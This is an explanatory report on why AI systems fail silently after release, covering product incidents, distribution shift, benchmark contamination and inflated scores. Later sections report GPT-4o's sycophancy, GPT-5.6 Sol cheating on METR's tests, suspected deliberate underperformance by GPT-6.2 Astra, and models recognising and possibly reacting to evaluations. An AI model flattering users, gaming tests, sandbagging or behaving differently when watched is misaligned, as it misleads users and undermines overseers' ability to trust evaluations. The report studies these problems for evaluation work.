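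Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One, on message queuing, ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. The bug also occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a quick test would not have triggered it. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

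The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. It passed the evaluations Anthropic had chosen for it. During the investigation, engineers removed the lines of Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

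Customers' estimates were much worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dave Kennedy, the head of a security firm, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 3% figure, which is the effect of one instruction on one evaluation, because Kennedy's team could have been exposed to several of the changes at once. Without the team's method, though, the 47% is weak evidence of how large the decline was. The complaints were more useful as a warning. Nolan reports that Anthropic at first attributed the problems to deliberate changes, made to reduce delays and respond to feedback about token use, and it published its full explanation only on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

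### An update that passed a trial with live users

A trial on real users can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

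OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The update generally scored well on prepared test sets. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results.

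The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. People often enjoy agreement, so a model that agrees too readily can do well on all of these. OpenAI had also added users' ratings to the model's training signals, which it thinks helped cause the problem. The test and the training therefore shared a weakness, and a larger test with the same measures would probably have given the same result with more confidence.

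OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of the full release, far sooner than Anthropic recognised its routing fault in August 2025. One likely reason is that OpenAI's update changed the model for everybody at once, whereas the routing fault at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred. OpenAI staff changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over behavioural concerns even when the A/B results looked good.

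### How common are failures like these?

The best evidence comes from Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models for business customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines the company's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 and classifies a subset of severe incidents by main symptom. Slow or failing service accounted for 49.8% and failed deployments for 35.7%. The remaining 14.5% were invalid outputs, where the service returned a bad result without an error. Most of these were poor answers, and the rest came from content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

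In the wider set, people such as engineers and customers detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The automatic monitors on the AI services also had a higher rate of false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%. The researchers attribute part of the gap to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of service. The newness of the AI services may explain another part, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. All the data came from one company, which did not allow the researchers to publish the number of incidents.

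Those records end in early 2024, and monitoring has probably improved since. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft platform for running AI models between April and June 2025. Automatic systems detected about 74% of them before a customer complained. Of all the incidents, about 74% involved code 500, the kind of error that monitors are built to catch. Only about five (3%) were invalid outputs caused by wrong settings.

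The difference between 14.5% and 3% doesn't show that invalid outputs became less common. Ranganathan and colleagues sorted incidents by cause, so they would have put a bad answer caused by an overloaded server in a different category. They also covered one platform for three months and left out less severe incidents, where a slight decline in quality is most likely to appear. A more basic limit of both studies is that a failure enters an incident database only after somebody notices it. The true share of silent failures could be higher than either figure, and these records cannot show by how much.

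Collections of public incidents have the opposite bias. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, but the incidents came from sources such as court documents and company post-mortems, which favour failures that did serious harm. Bajaj also wrongly counts the failure of the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software as an AI failure.

Status pages are little help in counting bad answers, even when a notice's title sounds relevant. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from 27 November, is about requests that returned errors. A customer searching the page for declines in quality would count it by mistake.

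### From uptime to useful responses

An operator can combine availability, speed and quality in one figure, the share of requests that get a useful response. Suppose a service answers 99.9% of requests, 98% of its answers arrive on time, and 95% of its answers are acceptable. If these are independent, so that a late answer is as likely to be acceptable as a prompt one, then

useful responses = 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.930

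or about 93%. Out of a million requests, 1,000 get no answer, about 20,000 get a late one, and about 49,000 get one that is on time but not acceptable. An availability monitor registers only the 1,000, which is 1.4% of the requests that went wrong.

By the same calculation, improving answers would increase the share of useful responses more than reducing downtime would. Raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99%, a tenfold cut in downtime, would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to that share. Raising the proportion of acceptable answers from 95% to 96% would add almost a full point.

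In practice, the three are unlikely to be independent. An overloaded server can make answers both late and bad. If every late answer is also bad, the useful share rises to 94.9%. The opposite can happen when a model gives its best answers after thinking for a long time, as Claude Code's high setting was meant to allow. If no late answer is bad, the two losses add up and the share falls to 92.9%. An operator that records all three results for each request can count the useful responses without assuming independence.

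The total changes by only two points, but individual customers can have very different experiences. Suppose sticky routing leaves a tenth of customers on a faulty server that gives bad answers half the time, while everyone else gets only acceptable answers. If all customers send the same number of requests, 95% of answers are still acceptable and the overall share of useful responses is still 93%. That share is 98% for most customers and 49% for those on the faulty server.

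## Why does a test result stop holding when conditions change?

The faults at Anthropic and OpenAI began when staff changed the product. Accuracy can also fall when nobody has changed the system and it has no bug, because people start using it on different cases.

### A test score is an average over cases

Let x be an input, such as a customer's question, y the right answer, and f(x) the system's answer. The cases a system meets come from some distribution D, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and right answer. The expected error is the system's chance of being wrong on a case from D:

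L_D(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y), for (x, y) drawn from D

Nobody has the full list of live cases, so a tester collects a sample and counts the share that the system gets wrong. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that almost every evaluation in machine learning relies on that share being close to the error on future cases. With a random sample of 10,000 cases, that share is usually within one percentage point of the expected error, but this margin applies only to the distribution the sample came from. A larger sample narrows the margin but does not bring the estimate closer to the error on a different distribution.

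If cases fall into types, and type k makes up a share q_k of the total and has error rate e_k, then

expected error = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … 

Suppose a system is 99% right on ordinary cases and 70% right on unusual ones.

| Share of unusual cases | Errors on ordinary cases | Errors on unusual cases | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 × 1% = 0.98% | 0.02 × 30% = 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.80 × 1% = 0.8% | 0.20 × 30% = 6% | 6.8% |

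The error rate more than quadruples, although the system is as good at each type of case as before. If the tester publishes the two error rates separately, customers can work out the total for their own mix. But a random test of 1,000 cases would include only about 20 unusual ones, so few that the measured accuracy on them could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The tester therefore has to seek out more unusual cases.

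### Covariate, label and concept shift

The probability of a case can be split up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

Researchers name a shift after the part that changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x), the right answer to each input | A spam filter gets a new user, who receives different email but agrees with other users about what is spam |
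| Label shift, or prevalence shift | P(y), how common each answer is | P(x given y), what the cases with each answer look like | A bank tests a fraud detector on payments that are half fraudulent, then runs it on payments that are nearly all honest |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), the right answer to an input | Often P(x) | A shop cuts its returns period from 90 days to 30, so the same question now has a different answer |

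Label shift is easy to miss because overall accuracy may not change. Suppose the bank's detector has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of fraudulent payments) and 90% specificity (it lets through 90% of legitimate ones). The table shows the results for 10,000 payments.

| | Half are fraudulent | 1% are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments flagged | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Honest payments flagged | 500 of 5,000 | 990 of 9,900 |
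| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 8.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

If p is the share of cases that are positive, the general formula is

share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

In live use, 11 of every 12 customers whose payments the bank stops are honest. The detector would need a specificity of 99.9%, with the same sensitivity, for 90% of its alarms to be right again. The calculation also assumes that fraud in live use looks like the fraud in the test.

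Real changes usually involve more than one row of the first table. For example, when a company opens in a second country, customers ask different questions in different proportions, and different consumer law applies.

### Shortcuts, and models that tie on the test

Some models' performance drops far more than others' when conditions change. One reason is shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a feature that happens to go with the right answer in its training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model trained on photos that mostly show cows in pasture and camels in desert may learn that an animal on grass is a cow.

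Suppose 95% of the cows in a photo collection are on grass and 95% of the camels are on sand. A model that looks only at the background scores 95%. It does just as well on a test set taken from the same collection, because the backgrounds follow the same pattern. But given photos of cows on a beach, it would label nearly all of them camels. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains mathematically why standard training can make a model rely on such shortcuts even in easy tasks, where one would expect it to succeed without them.

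A model that recognises the animal and a model that recognises the grass can get the same test score, and the training data may not determine which one the developer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained many models to spot tumour tissue in microscope images, then tested them on images from a hospital outside the training data, which stained and scanned its slides differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. A buyer who saw only the scores from the familiar hospitals could not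 have known which of these models would work at the new one.

### When people react to the system

Deploying a system can change the cases it handles. When a bank's detector starts blocking large fraudulent transfers, criminals can split them into small ones that look like ordinary shopping. The detector's sensitivity then falls because fraud no longer looks the way it did in the test. Ordinary users may also adapt. People who find that a chatbot handles simple questions well may start asking it hard ones, and if the share of hard questions goes from 2% to 20%, the error rate could rise as it did in the first example. To the operator, the model would seem to have gotten worse, even though only the questions had changed.

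*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that checking a large general-purpose model when conditions shift is more like monitoring a changing system than certifying a fixed one. That seems right wherever users or criminals learn from the system's behaviour. It matters less for a classifier of satellite photos, for example, because a wheat field doesn't change in response to how it is classified.

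### A limit on the live error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how high the error can go in new conditions. It applies to systems that choose between two answers. Write S for the source (the conditions of the test), T for the target (live use) and h for the model. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The live error is at most the test error plus two penalties, one for how much the inputs differ and one for how much the right answers conflict between testing and live use.

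The distance d depends on the family of models that h belongs to. It is twice the largest change, between test and live inputs, in how often any two models of that family disagree. An operator can estimate it without knowing any right answers. A rough method is to train a classifier to tell test inputs from live ones. If the classifier can do no better than guess, the two sets of inputs are close. (Estimating d from samples adds a margin of error, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

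The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of test error and live error that any single model in the family could achieve. Calculating λ requires labeled live cases, because nobody can count live errors without knowing the right answers.

In the returns policy example, suppose a chatbot answers yes or no to "can I still return this?" and is wrong 5% of the time. The shop then changes its policy, which reverses the right answer for 20% of the questions. Customers keep asking the same questions, so d is zero. But on each affected question, a model that is right under the old policy is wrong under the new one, so λ is at least 20% and the limit is at least 25%. The chatbot's error is now between 15% and 25%, depending on how many of its old mistakes have become correct. An operator who monitored only the questions would see no change and would still assume the error was 5%.

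Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version of the limit with separate terms for covariate shift and concept shift. This version has the same drawback, because measuring concept shift also requires live answers. Knowing how the inputs have changed doesn't guarantee a repair either. In a separate paper, Ben-David (2010) showed that a natural remedy, giving more weight to the training cases that resemble the new inputs, sometimes greatly increases the error.

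The real error is also often far below the limit, and Miller and colleagues note that such limits allow almost any pattern between test and live accuracy. Researchers had to run experiments to find out what usually happens.

### The replication studies of 2019 to 2021

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photos that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original process as closely as they could. They took photos uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period and paid online workers to select the ones that showed each object. When they ran existing classifiers on 10,000 of the new photos, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

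Chance could explain only about one point of that. The more accurate, mostly newer models lost slightly less than the others, whereas years of tuning to the old test set should have hurt the newest models most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder, and they tested the idea by choosing photos from the same pool in three ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points when the new photos matched the old ones in how often workers selected them. It fell by 3.2 points when at least 70% of workers had to select each photo, and rose by 2.1 when they used the photos that workers selected most often. All the photos had correct labels, so a detail of the selection procedure changed accuracy by about 14 points.

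*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found that the matching had not worked properly. Each photo's selection rate came from a small number of workers, so some photos had a high rate by luck, and matching on those rates let in photos that were less clear than the originals. After correcting for this, 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A careful team trying to copy a test had produced a noticeably harder one without realising it. The models still got those photos wrong, so the correction doesn't mean that they were better than they looked.

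Live use usually differs from a test by much more than that. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with changes that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, cameras and users. Four of its results, all for standard training methods, are below.

| Task | What changes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting tumour tissue | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
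| Classifying land use from satellite photos | Later years, in the worst-scoring region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing computer code | New codebases | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Flagging toxic comments | The worst-scoring demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |

These gaps are not typical, because Koh and colleagues deliberately picked datasets with large ones. They left out others they tried, including one on recognising objects on the road in different places, because accuracy hardly fell. *WILDS* is therefore good evidence that a gap can be large, but not of how often that happens. The researchers also tried three training methods meant to cope with such changes. These mostly did no better than standard training, except on the toxic comments, where one method raised the worst group's accuracy to 70%.

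Miller and colleagues then measured the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on familiar and on new data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, on axes stretched near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line in most cases. For ImageNet and its replication, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. Recht and colleagues' simpler formula for the same two test sets predicts that a model scoring 80% on the old photos will score about 69% on the new ones.

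This "accuracy on the line" pattern is partly reassuring for a buyer, because a test can overstate every model's accuracy and still rank the models correctly. The tumour images were an exception, though, and nobody can draw the line for new conditions without first measuring several models under them.

### Do the patterns hold for newer models?

The models in those experiments are now obsolete, and recent work has weakened the reassuring half of the result. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to sort chest X-rays by whether they showed a medical finding. Accuracy on the original test and accuracy on 71,433 images from a hospital system outside the training data followed the usual pattern, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for images on which the pattern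 reversed and found 55,000, more than three-quarters of the total. On these images the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that did better on the original test tended to do worse.

A computer that searches enough subsets may find a reversal by luck. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by checking the result on models not used in the search, and random subsets of the images still had a strong positive correlation. Patients with disorders of the lining of the lungs were also more common in the reversed group. In wildlife photos, the reversed group included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the remaining images were more like the daylight photos in the training data. The size of the reversed group varied a lot, and it made up only 6% of a benchmark of sketches. But where the group is large, a hospital that buys the top-scoring model could be choosing a worse one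 for many of its patients.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that, for a simple kind of model, mislabelled data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause the reversal. Salaudeen and three co-authors (2025) argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks follow the line because they don't contain the kind of shift that makes a shortcut fail.

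All of these were small, specialised models. For language models, the ranking result has held up reasonably well so far. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in standard benchmarks and gave them to 34 models. Scores fell, but the order of the models stayed largely the same, much as it had with the ImageNet replication. (Some of the fall may be due to models having memorised the original wording.)

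How far a score falls depends heavily on the change. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) includes these before-and-after results:

| Change to the input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Longer text | 97% | 96% |
| Different currency format | 96% | 91% |
| Typing errors | 96% | 80% |
| Another language | 98% | 83% |
| Reworded sentences | 98% | 71% |

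The starting scores are almost the same, so nobody can tell from them which change will lower performance. The best models of late 2026 would probably handle a typing error much better. The harder task for an operator is guessing which change will matter for the model it runs.

With a language model, the format of the test is also a condition that can change. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a benchmark as a distribution over questions, prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that pruned models, which engineers have cut down to make them cheaper to run, could often pick the right answer from a list but not produce it unaided. On one set of questions, the rate of such errors was 28.1% for Qwen3-8B, 38.7% for Mistral-7B and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini. Customers rarely give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from, so a multiple-choice score would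 be a poor guide to how these models perform in use.

Test results can also stop holding as time passes. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) tested models that sort search results by relevance and found that they did 5% to 15% worse on a set of recent queries than on established benchmarks. Newness may not be the whole cause, because the recent queries could be harder. In an example from Koh and colleagues, ears of wheat are harder to pick out where they grow densely, so a model moved to such a region will do worse, but so would a model trained there. To separate the effect of the change from the effect of harder data, researchers need to compare the model with one trained on the new conditions, which is seldom available for live use.

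### Does broad training data solve the problem?

There is a reasonable case for optimism, because an input is unusual only in comparison with what a model has seen, and developers now train models on much of the public web. Researchers used to test image classifiers by adding blur, noise or compression marks to clean photos. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that web images are full of such flaws, so a modern model was trained on them and usually handles them. Even if the model succeeds only because these flaws are familiar, the operator still benefits, since a customer with a blurry photo usually gets the right answer.

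A model's accuracy can drop on kinds of input that were missing from its training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined CLIP, an image model that learns from captions and was known for recognising drawings as well as photos. The researchers trained one version on 57 million photos, with drawings, paintings and other artwork filtered out, and another on a random web sample of the same size. The two were about equally good on photos, at 39.7% and 37.0%. On artwork, the version trained only on photos scored 17.8% and the other 39.6%. Most of CLIP's apparent skill with unfamiliar styles therefore came from having seen them in training. Encouragingly, artwork made up an estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample, so a modest share of relevant examples was enough to more than double the score.

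Li and colleagues later tested models on six artificial distortions that hardly occur online, such as rebuilding a photo from tiny pictures or covering it with stickers. One large model that was 99.8% accurate on clean photos averaged between 24.6% and 88.2%, depending on the distortion. These averages understate its ability because the researchers made the strongest level of each distortion so severe that people or a standard model could only guess. They also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models roughly matched the best people on three distortions and were far ahead on the other three. A few years earlier, people had been well ahead on tests of this kind. So the newer models have gained some ability to handle images unlike any they have seen, which coverage alone doesn't explain.

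Both experiments changed how the images looked but not the right answers. Broad data helps much less with concept shift, where the right answers themselves change. If a shop changed its returns policy last week, a model's training data contains only the old policy, perhaps on hundreds of pages. A chatbot that looks up the policy before answering can avoid giving the old one, as long as somebody has updated the page it reads.

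## Can the test itself inflate the score?

A test score can be too high even when the test cases look just like live ones. The model may have seen the answers in training, or the company may have reported the best of many attempts. The software around the model may suit the test better than it suits customers' work. Many models can also detect when they are being tested.

### Answers in the training data

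Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It raises a score just as a larger share of easy cases would. Suppose a fifth of the questions have leaked, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 60% of new ones. It scores 67% on the test, but customers who ask new questions get correct answers 60% of the time.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard measure of how well models write software. Each task comes from an issue that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 public Python projects. A model edits the code without seeing the tests, and it succeeds if its version passes all of them. The projects are public, so the original fixes are too. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the set.

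OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the company's staff found the contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that they considered almost impossible. One required a setting with a specific name that the task description did not give. In its reasoning, the model recalled the name and roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

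OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the original fixes and varied its approach to draw out what the other model remembered. A judge model rated the replies, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced original fixes or exact details for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone.

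A model that recites a fix was almost certainly trained on it, but failing to recite a fix doesn't rule that out. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many points contamination added. The 31 suspicious tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, but this is only a rough guide, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by luck and memorization may also have helped it with easier tasks.

The set also had a fault that lowered scores. OpenAI asked engineers to review 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. A programmer who failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so they had little room to improve without knowing the answers.

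OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix. A company choosing a coding model can also test it on recent work from its own private code, which is much less likely to be in the training data.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

A developer can get an inflated score without any leak by testing many versions of a model and publishing the highest result. Every score includes some luck, and the highest one usually includes more good luck than the rest. If n versions are equally good, then

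expected best score ≈ true accuracy + m(n) × σ

where σ is the typical size of the chance error in one score, and m(n) grows with the number of versions (it is about 0.56 for two and 1.54 for ten). The table shows the result when every version's true accuracy is 80% and their errors are independent.

| Versions tested | Expected best score, 100 questions | Expected best score, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
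| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 81% |
| 10 | 86% | 83% |
| 50 | 89% | 84% |

The inflation is smaller if the versions often make the same mistakes. A developer can remove it by retesting the top-scoring version on new questions, where its expected score is again 80%. Running one model many times and reporting the best run also inflates the score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site allowed a small group of companies to test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead on the Arena's scale should win about 64% of votes against its rival.

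Some of that gain could be real, since a company that builds ten different models and releases the best one has a better product. But the researchers also entered their own models on the live site and found that a company could gain an advantage by submitting several versions even when they were identical. That part of the gain comes from luck and doesn't benefit customers.

### One model, two scores

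ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one test setup and 70.3% with another, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, this setup keeps their private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

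| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 100% score is more relevant to a buyer who will use Astra with the same memory features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that ChatGPT and Codex both use these features. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable, because a test that removes a feature customers have will understate the performance they get. The adapted run was also cheaper, at about $4,100 compared with $24,200.

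Astra's 70.3% is the right score for comparing it with another company's model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it with 81.2% on the same standard setup, but a buyer who compared Fable's 81.2% with Astra's 100% would conclude that Astra was ahead. The standard score also gives companies whose own software discards the model's reasoning between steps a reason to expect worse results, though it doesn't measure how much worse.

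*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web) attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score to the harness, the software around the model. The harness clearly made a large difference, but the model mattered too. When OpenAI used the same two features with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, that model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to only 38.3%.

The 99.9% was also the best of six results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports adapted scores from 96.7% to 99.9%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, with an average of 98.3%. Picking the best result therefore added 1.6 points over the average, while changing the setup added 37.

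Neither of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores measures how often it will complete ordinary office work. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. Mowshowitz quotes Every, a 30-person company where nobody who tried the model on their own work switched back to it, partly because it stopped too soon on large coding jobs. Other users he quotes found it excellent for mathematics. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they concern the kind of work customers pay for.

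Scoring rules can also change the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests more often than any public model before it. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number a reliable measurement.

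### Can models tell when somebody is testing them?

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. Nine leading models were asked to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best result was an AUROC of 0.83, or 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

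Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models, including several newer ones, and 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it seemed to come from a real task or an assessment, and chose the questions that worked best for that model. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. Comparing these figures with those from 2025 is risky because both the transcripts and the questions changed.

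The models may have been responding partly to writing style. All of them rated real conversations with Claude as more natural than real conversations with other assistants, and which assistant was talking explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. A model could therefore seem better or worse at spotting tests depending on which assistants' conversations the researchers had collected.

Asking a model directly also reveals little about whether it would wonder if it was being tested when no one asked. Developers look for that in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test more often as training went on, rising from 20% to 80%. *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a summary of a report that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives a rate of about 29% for Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour. The two models' rates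 come from different tests, so they don't show a decline. Both are likely to be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Developers were still raising the issue in autumn 2026 in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, as one of the limits on what its alignment results show. OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra.

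### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would with a customer. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't can't show whether recognition changes its behaviour, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the easiest to handle well. The model would then behave better in them whether or not it had noticed the test.

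Experiments that change the model's internal state give stronger evidence. Researchers look for a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with recognising a test, then strengthen or suppress it while the model works on the same task. Li and colleagues cite two such studies from 2025, by Abdelnabi and Salem and by Hua and colleagues, along with work by Anthropic. In each case, the intervention changed the model's behaviour on safety-related tasks. But altering a model's internal activity can also have side effects unrelated to recognising tests, which weakens the evidence.

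A model may behave better during a test because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. Mowshowitz suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of this because its scores on some biology tests fell slightly, but a small fall could have many causes, and one outside evaluator found large improvements in the same field.

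The experiments that Li and colleagues cite concern safety-related behaviour. They give good reason to doubt a model's perfect record in a safety test, but much weaker reason to think that a chatbot answers refund questions more accurately when it recognises a test.

### Tests that use real conversations

One way to make a test harder for a model to recognise is to base it on real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method that replays past conversations, with privacy protections, and has a new model write the next reply. Staff can then estimate, before release, how often the new model would misbehave in ordinary use.

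OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.4 and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* looks at the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, which is close to chance. The model also reasoned about being tested roughly as often in the replays as in real use. These results are encouraging, but a reliability claim requires predicting the rate itself, which is harder than predicting the direction of a large change.

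How a company selects the conversations matters as much as where they come from. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on cases from real traffic that its existing models had handled badly, and it cautioned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. Such a set helps find weaknesses, but it would make a product look much less reliable than it is.

Replayed conversations may still contain clues that the model is being tested. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and the original assistant's style still affected whether a conversation looked real. This is consistent with OpenAI's result because Li and colleagues asked their models directly, whereas OpenAI counted how often its model raised the subject unprompted.

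The method is hardest to apply to agents. A chatbot's next reply depends mostly on the conversation so far, which OpenAI has on record. An agent's next step also depends on files, network services and the results of earlier actions, which may have changed or disappeared. OpenAI uses another model to imitate them, so the accuracy of the forecast for an agent depends on how closely that model matches the originals.

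## Why can an agent complete a task once and fail it the next time?

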